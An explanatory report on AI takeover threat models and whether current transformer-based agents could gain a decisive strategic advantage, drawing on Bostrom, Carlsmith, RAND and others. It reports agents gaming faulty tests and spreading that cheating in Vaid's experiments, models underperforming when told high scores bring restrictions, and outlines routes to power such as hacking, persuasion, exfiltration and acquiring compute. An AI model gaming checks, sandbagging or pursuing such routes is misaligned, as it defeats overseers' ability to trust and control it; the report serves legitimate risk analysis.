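# Capacities for decisive strategic action by AI systems, and whether current architectures have them

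## What is decisive strategic action, and what is meant by an AI architecture?

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or other resources large enough that its holder could dominate the world against all opposition. In some accounts of AI catastrophe, an AI system gains such a lead and people cannot take the power back. A common reply is that today's systems could not do this because their basic design lacks something essential, such as lasting memory or the ability to plan. Judging that reply requires some idea of what the system would have to do, and of what "design" refers to in a product that combines a neural network, its training and a good deal of ordinary software.

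### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's chapter summary for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead of its rivals that it alone would determine the future. The holder of the advantage need not be a machine. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes a school of thought in which the first actor to build superintelligent AI, most likely a great power, keeps control of it and so dominates everyone else. People who expect humanity to lose control of such an AI largely agree with this school about how powerful it would be, but disagree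 about who would hold that power. This report covers the case in which the AI system itself holds it.

A decisive advantage is always relative to the opposition. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. One reader of Grace's summary suggested that the United States may have had a decisive advantage in 1945, when it alone possessed atomic bombs and could have struck Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that the ruin of a few more cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can settle that argument, but it suggests that even sole possession of the most destructive weapon in existence may not be enough.

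Great ability does not guarantee a strategic advantage either. Grace notes that all the running copies of an AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity and still hold no strategic advantage, because different owners control different copies and use them for different ends. In the same summary, guest contributor Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, adds that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them alone. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and considers this conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that a project does not need to outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies or steal what others make. Much of the disagreement about AI takeover depends on whether that objection is right.

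An AI system could cause an enormous disaster without gaining a decisive advantage. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposes the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead that is enough to cause a global catastrophe, with ten million deaths or more, but not necessarily enough to rule the world. Sotala wants a second term because an AI system might act early. If several rival systems each stood to lose by waiting, one of them might attempt a takeover with poor odds, kill hundreds of millions of people and then fail. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, make a similar distinction by rating scenarios on severity and persistence, the second of which corresponds to "decisive". They call loss of control "bounded" if it does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost,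 and "strict" if it is permanent.

Human extinction is also distinct from a decisive strategic advantage, because either can occur without the other. An AI system that destroyed humanity and itself in the same attack would not dominate anyone. Destruction may also be easier than domination. Sotala observes that whoever is authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with no more than human intelligence, while a ruler also has to withstand later attacks. Conversely, a system could hold a decisive advantage and leave everyone alive. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) counts extinction as one of four ways in which humanity could lose its future. Another is a "flawed realization", in which civilisation reaches its full technological powers in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. Permanent rule by an indifferent machine would fit that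 description even if nobody died.

People could also lose their influence slowly, without any contest. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human work. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits, for instance, has less reason to listen to citizens whose labour it no longer needs. Each firm or ministry that hands a task to AI may be acting sensibly, but the combined effect of those choices could still be irreversible. No AI system has to plan this outcome or defeat anyone for it to happen, so evidence that current systems are poor strategists would do little to rule it out. One weak point is the assumption of uninterrupted technical progress, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies in its critique of such scenarios.

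### Ability and inclination

Strategic action means pursuing a distant goal in the real world while other agents react, resist and change their plans. It is decisive when it wins an advantage that the other agents cannot undo. Whether an AI system could act this way is a separate question from whether it would.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats AI systems' abilities and their tendency to seek power as separate premises. The premise about ability is that it will become possible and affordable to build systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using models of the world. They also have "strategic awareness", meaning that their models represent the effects of gaining or keeping power with reasonable accuracy. Carlsmith gives a separate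 probability to the premise that such systems would seek power in ways nobody intended, and a reader can reject that premise while accepting the one about ability.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, similarly distinguishes capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that offers the opportunity. Published evidence often does not separate these. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points that way but has serious weaknesses. Some of the properties are abilities, such as persuasion and autonomous replication (copying oneself to new computers and keeping the copies running), while others, such as self-preservation, are largely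 propensities. The combined judgment therefore does not measure ability alone, and it covers only models released up to mid-2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly cautions that tests of replication or resistance to shutdown are evidence about component abilities and do not establish that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

This report is about what AI systems are able to do. Their inclinations matter here only because they can distort measurements of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions.

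### How a current AI agent is built

Here, "architecture" means the design of the neural network itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word more loosely when it calls an arrangement of three cooperating agents a "three-agent architecture", although all three can run on the same kind of network. People arguing about the limits of AI often switch between the two senses, so it helps to look at an agent's parts separately. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its booking program occasionally charges a customer twice, and the job takes several hours.

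At the bottom is the network, which in most leading systems is a transformer. Software first cuts the program's code and error logs into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention lets every token draw on the tokens before it. The layer computes a "query" q for the current token, and a "key" k and a "value" v for that token and every earlier one. Token j then receives the weight

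exp(q·k_j/√d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i/√d),

where d is the length of the query and key lists, and the layer adds up the values in proportion to those weights. This is how the name of a payment function in an error log can connect with the definition of that function thousands of tokens earlier. After the last layer the network gives a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

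Two features of this design come up often in arguments about limits. The first is that the number of layers is the same for easy and hard tokens, so a single pass allows only a limited number of computation steps. Computer scientists have proved theorems about what such a pass can and cannot do. A model can take more steps by writing out a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that becomes part of the text it processes next. The second feature is that the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, stay fixed while it works. Developers can train the model further and release an update, but hours of work on the booking program don't change the weights. The model can use only what training put into the weights and what currently fits in the context window, the text it can take into account at one time.

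Training determines the network's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first train the network on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. With text, the network learns to predict what comes next. A network that has learned to continue millions of programs and bug reports has also learned a good deal about why payment systems charge people twice. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward. Where a computer can check the answer, the reward can be automatic. For example, the model attempts a repair, software runs the program's tests, and the model is rewarded if they pass. Habits such as reproducing a fault before trying to fix it can come from this stage. The same transformer design can therefore produce a system that merely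 continues text or one that debugs competently, depending on the training. The report's account of recent progress supports this, since it attributes the gains since January 2025 increasingly to this later training and to extra computation at the time of use, and less to larger models alone.

A trained model only produces text, which the software around it, called the scaffold, turns into action. When the model writes a command to run the booking program, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the context window. This may repeat hundreds of times, and eventually the window fills up. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the situation to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic's solution used one agent to prepare the working environment and another to make progress in small steps,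 leaving clear records for the next session. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) lists the parts of such a setup: a structured file of required features, enforced tests, a saved version after every change, and a start-up script so that each session begins with a working program. In the booking case, the notes might record that a retry after a network timeout looks suspicious, that a particular test reproduces the double charge, and that the first fix failed.

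Finally, several copies of a model can share the job. Anthropic's arrangement has a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator that criticises it, and it built complete applications without human help. InfoQ reports five to fifteen rounds of revision per run, with some runs lasting up to four hours. Applied to the booking program, one copy could plan the search, another could edit the code, and a third could try to make the program charge twice again. The copies can have identical weights but differ in their instructions and the contents of their context windows, so the evaluator can approach a repair without the reasoning that produced it. Adding copies requires only more computing power, but they act as a single actor only to the extent that their work serves a single plan, which is a small-scale example of Grace's point about ability and advantage.

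The statement "the architecture lacks memory" can be true of the network but false of the agent, at least in its plain sense. If the job stops on Monday evening and resumes on Tuesday with an empty context window, the network has kept no trace of the double charge, but the agent can open Monday's notes, find the failed repair and carry on from there. A critic could still object that notes hold only what an earlier session put in them, whereas a human programmer comes away from a job like this somewhat better at the next one. In November 2025, Anthropic itself described consistent progress across many context windows as an unsolved problem. This objection is about how good a substitute the notes are, and only tests of the whole agent can settle that, since the fact that the weights stay fixed does not.

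### What "current architectures cannot do this" claims

When applied to decisive strategic action, the sentence combines four claims, all of which must be true. With lasting memory as the supposed gap, the claims are as follows.

1. **The ability is needed.** Gaining a decisive advantage takes lasting memory, and no other route gets to the same place without it. Support for this has to come from an analysis of the task, including the abilities on lists such as Bostrom's "superpowers", and from human history.

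2. **The network lacks it.** A transformer with fixed weights and a finite context window cannot have the ability, however developers train it. A theorem can support this claim. An experiment in which one model fails supports it less well, since a differently trained model of the same design might succeed.

3. **Nothing built around the network supplies it.** Notes, databases, repeated attempts and teams of copies all fall short, even when skilled engineers put them together. Tests of a bare model have no bearing here.

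4. **No quick redesign would supply it.** This is a forecast about research, including research that AI systems carry out. Grace quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who in nine years as an AI researcher never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. Hanson left the field some two decades before the transformer appeared, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits that one design with significant improvements in translation, language processing, and image and speech recognition.

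## Which abilities would an AI system need?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about which combination of abilities an AI system would need to escape human control, and how strong each would have to be. Stix and colleagues find the same lack of consensus about the smaller skills that make up each ability. Researchers disagree partly because they have different outcomes in mind. A system that set out to kill every human would have to manage without human workers afterwards, whereas one that took control of governments could leave them in their jobs.

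### Four lists and their purposes

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a very capable AI system by the tasks it can carry out. Test scores would not be enough, in his view, because we would not know what an AI with a measured IQ of 6,455 could accomplish. He lists six tasks and calls sufficient excellence at any of them a "superpower". Intelligence amplification means making AI systems, including the system itself, more intelligent. Strategizing means planning, forecasting and setting priorities to reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents. Social manipulation means understanding people well enough to recruit them or change what they do. Hacking means finding and exploiting security flaws in computers. Technology research could produce weapons or surveillance systems, and economic productivity earns money that buys influence and hardware.

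A system has the superpower of intelligence amplification, technology research or economic productivity only if it substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined in that area, so only one agent can hold each of these at a time. For the other three, the system is compared with strategic rivals in strategizing, with the people it tries to influence in social manipulation, and with computer security experts in hacking. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group as Grace's summary, recounts the course of events Bostrom had in mind: an AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and finally acts in the open.

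Carlsmith set a lower bar because the argument was a different one. It concerns AI systems that together disempower nearly everyone, and pays less attention to a single actor dominating the world. The details of the three conditions show how low the bar is:

- Advanced capability, or better-than-human performance at some tasks that bring power, can come from engineering or hacking as well as from science, strategy or persuasion. Many smaller programs working together can meet the condition.
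- Agentic planning has to serve the system's own objectives. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request, with no objective of its own that the plan would serve, does not qualify.
- Strategic awareness comes in degrees. A system that had enough of it could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could. It would also use the answers in its plans. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

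Carlsmith does not assume that such a system can modify itself or keep learning while in use, or that it has long-term goals. This matters for the claim that transformers lack something essential. Even if a fixed network can never learn lastingly from experience, it could still meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions, unless such learning is necessary for beating the best humans at a task such as political strategy.

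The online post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* combines the abilities into one milestone. It proposes that people worried about AI agents should watch for "strategically superhuman" ones, which are "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". In today's world, such an agent needs at least three abilities. It has to model and predict the world accurately in some broad domain, especially individual people and groups. It needs social skills, including persuasion, delegation and coalition building. It also has to plan robustly and acquire resources over years, adjusting as the situation changes. The post associates these skills with world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen.

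The proposal is meant as an alternative to "artificial general intelligence", a term that usually implies competence across a very wide range of tasks, many of which do not matter for gaining power. The post gives the example of an AI that cannot physically solve a Rubik's Cube but can pay or persuade somebody who can. The author does not expect AI agents to pose existential risks before they match humans at strategy, but thinks they probably will soon afterwards. Some readers found the standard hard to define, partly because it changes as human groups acquire better tools.

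Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, studied whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team started from extinction as the outcome and identified four requirements for causing it, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes from the study. The AI would need the objective of causing extinction, the ability to integrate with key "cyber-physical systems" (machinery under computer control), the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

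| List | Outcome in view | Abilities | Motives | Resources or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superpowers | One system takes over the world | Intelligence amplification; strategizing; social manipulation; hacking; technology research; economic productivity | None listed | None listed, though the system needs some way to communicate with people |
| Carlsmith | AI systems together disempower nearly everyone, permanently | Advanced capability; agentic planning; strategic awareness | None listed, beyond having some objective | None listed |
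| *Not all capabilities will be created equal* | Humanity passes a point of no return | Predicting people and events; social skills; planning and acquiring resources over years | None in the definition | Enough resources to rival the most capable human groups |
| RAND's extinction study | Every human being dies | Persuading or deceiving people and avoiding detection; operating without human maintainers (in part) | The objective of causing extinction | Control of key physical systems; machines and power supplies that run without people |

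The columns overlap in places. An AI might gain control of physical systems by breaking into them, which takes skill, or an operator might hand over control because automation is convenient. Stix and colleagues separate the two by calling the authorisations that people give a system "permissions", and they recommend restricting these to what the task strictly requires. Surviving without maintainers also depends partly on skill at repairs and partly on what machines exist. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away" from giving hostile AI a body. That would make one of the four requirements much easier to meet, even if AI systems had become no more intelligent.

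The "strategically superhuman" proposal also depends more on resources than its name suggests. One commenter on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* doubted that humanity would have lost as soon as someone switched on a small, unrestricted agent on a laptop. The author replied that such an agent would qualify only if it had the resources to act on the scale of the most capable human groups. The commenter still doubted that even those groups are very powerful without a lot of resources, but agreed that a system with better-than-human strategy and $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage. Including resources in the definition helps identify when danger begins, but makes it less useful for finding out what a given model can do, because the same model would qualify only with a large budget.

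AI companies mostly test for narrower abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that most leading developers now evaluate new models for various abilities relevant to loss of control. Its partial list of such abilities includes deception, persuasion, autonomous replication and situational awareness, which is the ability to access and use information about oneself and one's circumstances. Situational awareness is narrower than Carlsmith's strategic awareness, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and still have a poor idea of what would happen if it gained control of a company or a government ministry. Uuk and colleagues divide autonomous replication into exfiltration, which means getting a copy out of the developer's control, and adaptation to the new surroundings. A system that could do both would be harder to shut down, but it would still have to find a way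 to gain power.

### Ability matters less than the margin over opponents

An agent without opponents would need surprisingly little ability. Bostrom imagines a "singleton", a political order so well coordinated internally that it has no rivals, which is also patient and careful about risks to its own existence. Bostrom argues that it could start with no more technology and intelligence than humanity has today, develop whatever it lacked over time, and eventually spread through much of the reachable universe. Bostrom suggests that humans may have had enough ability for this 20,000 years ago, when their best equipment was stone axes and bone tools. If that is right, world domination is difficult because other agents try to prevent it, not because it requires a high absolute level of ability. An AI system would therefore need a sufficient advantage over those agents.

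Researchers disagree about the extent to which greater intelligence would provide that advantage. Bostrom traces humanity's dominance to a slightly expanded set of mental faculties compared with other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objects that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and brought no such power. Bostrom compares a superintelligent machine's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. Carlsmith, who takes the risk seriously, concedes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, and that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

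Humans may have become powerful by accumulating knowledge. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* notes that Bostrom's own account emphasizes cultural transmission, and asks why we should credit general intelligence when better ways of storing and communicating information might explain human power. Another argues that people 20,000 years ago had abilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. A third replies that those people had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. General intelligence and accumulated knowledge probably both contributed. If accumulated knowledge was a large part of the explanation, an AI system would need a way to build on what it had already learned. It might not need to store that knowledge in its own network, since humans keep most of theirs in books, institutions and other people's heads.

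### How one ability can buy another

A system does not need all of Bostrom's superpowers at the start. One with intelligence amplification could give itself the other five, and one that is good at strategy might arrange for human researchers to improve it. This makes it hard to show that any single ability is necessary.

Computing power is a convenient example because almost any plan could use more of it. Suppose a system needs ten times as much as it has. If it has money, it could rent machines, as companies do. If it is persuasive, it could convince its owner to increase the budget or find an investor who will pay. If it is good at programming, it could make its software more efficient and get more work out of the same machines. If it is good at hacking, it might use other people's machines. In each case, the system ends up with more effective computing power, which it could then use to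 earn more money or do more research.

One contributor to the *Superintelligence 8* discussion describes several ways an AI system could use one ability to gain others. A system with extraordinary skill at social manipulation could induce human AI researchers to help improve it. A lot of money and ordinary human persuasiveness would probably also work, and the system could get the money through productive work or hacking. Technology research would also bring in money if the system had some basic ability to navigate the economy. The contributor thinks human-level strategy would be enough for all of this.

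However, opponents can interrupt these exchanges of one ability for another. Another reader in the discussion worried about an AI that only traded shares, but did so well enough to gather trillions of dollars. Somebody replied that the world would shut down the stock markets, or make buyers sign on paper in person, before it tolerated that much dominance by one actor. Someone else thought that a trading system might make some billions but would then have to buy companies and run them. Similarly, a cloud provider will rent a few hundred machines to a customer it knows little about, but an order large enough to alter the balance of power between states would attract attention from competitors and governments. Exchanging one ability for another might therefore be easy on a small scale but very hard on the scale that a decisive advantage requires.

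Each exchange also depends on some competence in other areas. Bostrom allows that even an AI that excels at engineering and has few other skills might need a wide range of abilities to interpret requests, obtain materials and cope with unexpected faults. Even skill at improving AI might not lead to skill at strategy. According to *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a system that improved itself very rapidly would have to learn about people almost entirely from existing data, because it would have no time to interact with them. According to the paper, it is implausible that this would keep the system from becoming superhuman at strategy, but the possibility cannot be ruled out.

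Some abilities are easier to replace than others. A system could do without economic productivity if it were good enough at persuasion or hacking to get money in other ways. Planning is harder to replace, because a system with several ways to get computing power still has to choose between them and use what it gets toward a larger goal.

It is just as hard to show that a set of abilities is sufficient. Carlsmith describes the three conditions as closer to necessary than sufficient, so some systems that met them would pose little threat. He also doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient. Bostrom's superpowers come closer to being sufficient, but largely because of how he defines them. An agent that is better at technology research than the rest of civilisation combined would clearly have an excellent chance of dominating it, but this doesn't establish how much less capable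 an agent could be and still win. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, along with weak existing safeguards, as conditions for catastrophe caused by an autonomous AI. They caution that such properties are neither a universal checklist nor enough on their own.

### Killing everyone and taking control are different tasks

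RAND makes the strictest claim in any of the lists, that all four of its requirements are necessary, but it applies this claim only to extinction. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to refute it with scenarios involving nuclear weapons, disease and deliberate changes to the climate.

Nuclear war came closest to confirming the hypothesis that AI could not cause human extinction. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even an AI that launched them all would probably leave survivors, because there are too many people, spread too widely, for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. The study found no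 plausible way for an AI to overcome these constraints.

The researchers found disease harder to dismiss and did not rule it out, though they could not determine whether it was a likely extinction risk. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to find and kill them too. By then the AI's own operation would be at risk. The Sociable quotes the study's judgment that the infrastructure on which AI currently depends "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

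The climate scenario challenged the hypothesis most. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise production on that scale while hiding the purpose from international monitors. According to The Sociable, the researchers accept this as a true extinction threat but say it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. They also recognise that an attacker could combine methods, so no single method would have to reach everyone.

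These are good reasons to think that an AI could not cause extinction easily or by accident. Several rest on facts about geography and the size of the human population that greater intelligence would not change. An AI's dependence on human maintenance is a weaker reason, because that dependence would shrink as robots and automated power plants spread. Sienicki and Sienicki also treat extinction as a claim that needs its own argument, because even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. A convincing argument has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival in remote places would all fail.

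The following month, the Existential Risk Observatory published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The Observatory first objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to the three routes in the study. It also considers trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than oneself an unpromising method. This is a fair objection to any general conclusion, since the failure of three scenarios cannot show that every other scenario would fail. However, the reply does not supply a fourth scenario. When a commenter asked for a concrete example, the Observatory mainly answered that an AI could take control first and then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time.

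The Observatory's other main argument is that humans could lose control to an AI with far less violence than extinction would take, because conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in May 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The Observatory also doubts RAND's view that an AI would need capable robots to spread a disease, because an AI could hire or persuade people to do the work.

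Rotterdam does show that a population may give up long before it is close to destruction. But the German army was already inside the Netherlands when the bombs fell, and the example does not show how an AI would acquire a force that made resistance look pointless. The occupation also ended five years later because Germany's other enemies defeated it, so Germany had conquered the Netherlands without a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense. Another commenter correctly said in RAND's defense that it had deliberately limited its study to extinction, so the study and the reply are largely about different questions.

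RAND's requirements change considerably if the AI aims for control. It no longer needs the objective of killing everyone. It can do without robots and automated power stations as long as people keep working, and it may be able to control machinery by controlling the people who operate it. Persuasion and concealment remain important, although threats might replace them once the AI is strong enough. But an AI in control has to withstand later attacks, as Sotala noted, and billions of people would still be alive who could cut its power supply or build rival systems.

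### Five abilities to look for

Leaving aside motives and resources, five abilities either recur in the lists or follow from the arguments about them. Several listed items are instances of these five abilities. For example, hacking, persuasion and concealment are all ways of acting against opposition.

Long-range planning means pursuing a goal over months or years, dividing it into steps and revising them as circumstances change. Bostrom includes it in strategizing, and the "strategically superhuman" proposal explicitly includes it too. Carlsmith requires planning but not long-term goals, so a system could in principle accumulate power through a series of shorter projects. Someone or something would still have to coordinate those projects, and keeping power afterwards is itself a long project.

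Judgment is the ability to choose well when nobody can quickly check the answer. A system seeking power would have to decide which allies to trust, when secrecy was no longer useful, and whether a large purchase of computers would provoke a government. A system that can exchange one ability for another needs more judgment, because it has more options and some of them would expose it.

The ability to act against opposition is the most likely to be necessary, because a decisive advantage is by definition an advantage over others. A system may write excellent code or give sound business advice when everyone around it cooperates, yet fail against a security team that changes its defences or a negotiator who notices that it is bluffing. Tests without an opponent therefore provide little evidence about this ability.

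The case that a system would need to learn from experience is weaker. The arguments for it are that accumulated knowledge has played an important role in human history and that a system would need to adapt over years of conflict. Carlsmith's conditions do not include learning after deployment, and a system might be able to learn enough by keeping written records. How much it would need to learn depends on how quickly its opponents learn, because a system that repeated its mistakes would become predictable.

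Research covers two of Bostrom's superpowers, technology research and intelligence amplification. A system might take power using existing technology, without inventing anything new. But research could make up for weakness in the other four abilities, if skill at improving AI extends to qualities such as judgment, where improvements can't be tested quickly.

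## Could numbers, speed and access make up for limited ability?

AI systems that were no cleverer than their opponents might still outnumber them, work faster, or control something important because people had put them in charge. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* makes the case for numbers. It recaps Bostrom's superpowers but argues that AI could defeat humanity without them. The systems in its main example can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, roughly as well as a skilled human, and they are dangerous because there are hundreds of millions of them. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

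This is a fairly high standard of ability. If the argument works, AI would not have to be superhuman to win, but the argument does not settle whether large numbers could make up for a system's failure at much of what remote workers do.

### The arithmetic of copies

Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever has the computers to train one can also run a great many copies. Karnofsky calculates how many:

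1. Assume that training the first such system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations.
2. Assume that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time.
4. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of running time, or 300 million copies running for one year each.

Karnofsky adapted the two inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation it would take to train and run an AI able to transform the economy. He assumed that such AI would arrive around 2036. The resulting workforce would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky calls this a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more machines and find ways to use the existing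 ones more efficiently.

The same calculation for a model of 2026 needs three inputs. Leading developers rarely publish the real figures, so the following are round assumptions. Training takes C = 10^27 operations. Processing one token takes c = 10^12 operations, which would suit a network that uses 500 billion of its weights for each token, at two operations per weight. A copy has to process r = 10 tokens per second to do a person's work at a person's pace. The number of copies that can run for a year is then

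C / (c × r × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 million.

That is about a hundredth of Karnofsky's estimate, because the assumed training run uses a thousandth of the computing power his does, while each copy needs a tenth as much to run.

| Assumptions | Copies running for one year |
|---|---|
| As above | 3.2 million |
| Training takes 10^28 operations | 32 million |
| Each token takes 10^13 operations | 320,000 |
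| A person's work takes 100 tokens per second | 320,000 |
| All three less favourable: 10^26 operations, 10^13 per token, 100 tokens per second | 3,200 |
| All three more favourable: 10^28 operations, 10^11 per token, 1 token per second | 3.2 billion |

A tenfold change in any one input changes the answer tenfold, and changing all three moves it from the staff of a medium-sized company to more than half the world's workers. The third input is the hardest to estimate, because an agent that reads a large body of code, tries several repairs and checks each one may use many more tokens than it would take to write out a person's thoughts. No number of tokens is enough for work that the model cannot do at all.

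A copy can run for all 8,760 hours of a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. The developer could also run more copies at once than the calculation suggests, over a shorter period. If training took three months, the same computers could run nearly 13 million copies at once for the next three months.

Running copies of an AI system faster on the same machines does not increase the total work they do. A copy that runs ten times as fast uses ten times as much computation per second, so the machines can support only a tenth as many copies. Fewer, faster copies are still better when each step depends on the one before, or when the system has to act before a defender responds. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that speed often matters this much. They point out that when a task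 needs superhuman reactions, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast part and keep control of the whole. But an intruder in a computer network, unlike a reactor, might change its methods to defeat such a tool.

### Would the copies work as one?

The calculation assumes that the copies share one purpose, like employees of a single firm. Karnofsky states this assumption at the start, and a footnote suggests that the copies could coordinate by emailing each other. But they would also have to agree on a plan, divide the work and hide the plan from the people supervising them, all of which are harder than sending messages.

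*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence about how agents influence one another. It reports 17 preregistered experiments on cheating, with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. They were instructed not to write code that merely fitted the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

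When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared file that listed each teammate's previous submission and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents whose file contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated as well.

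Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The cheating spread without a leader or a plan. This undermines one reason for thinking that a large population of agents would stay harmless, which is that each copy would have to go wrong by itself. But the agents did not coordinate in the way Karnofsky's argument requires. Each worked on its own copy of a problem and cheated to pass its own test, without having to take on a special role, wait for the others or hide anything. The cheating did not last in the networks either, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

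Honest agents could also discourage cheating. In an experiment where the file did not label the cheat, a warning from one honest agent in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. Agents that respond so strongly to what they read might be hard to keep to a secret plan if defenders could send them messages. Warnings did much less once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite them. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so behaviour that spreads among copies of one model may not spread to another company's model. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so it is uncertain how often such cheating would start by itself elsewhere.

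### More workers, same mistakes

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the value of asking many of them. Suppose n copies each estimate how a government would react to some move, and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their answers is then only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of just 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent advisers. Different instructions and different information would lower the correlation, but a shared record like the one in Vaid's study could raise it again.

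Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if essential institutions rely on the same models, they may fail together. Shared weaknesses could therefore help an attacker if every hospital and bank used the same model, but they would hurt an AI system whose own copies all fell for the same trick.

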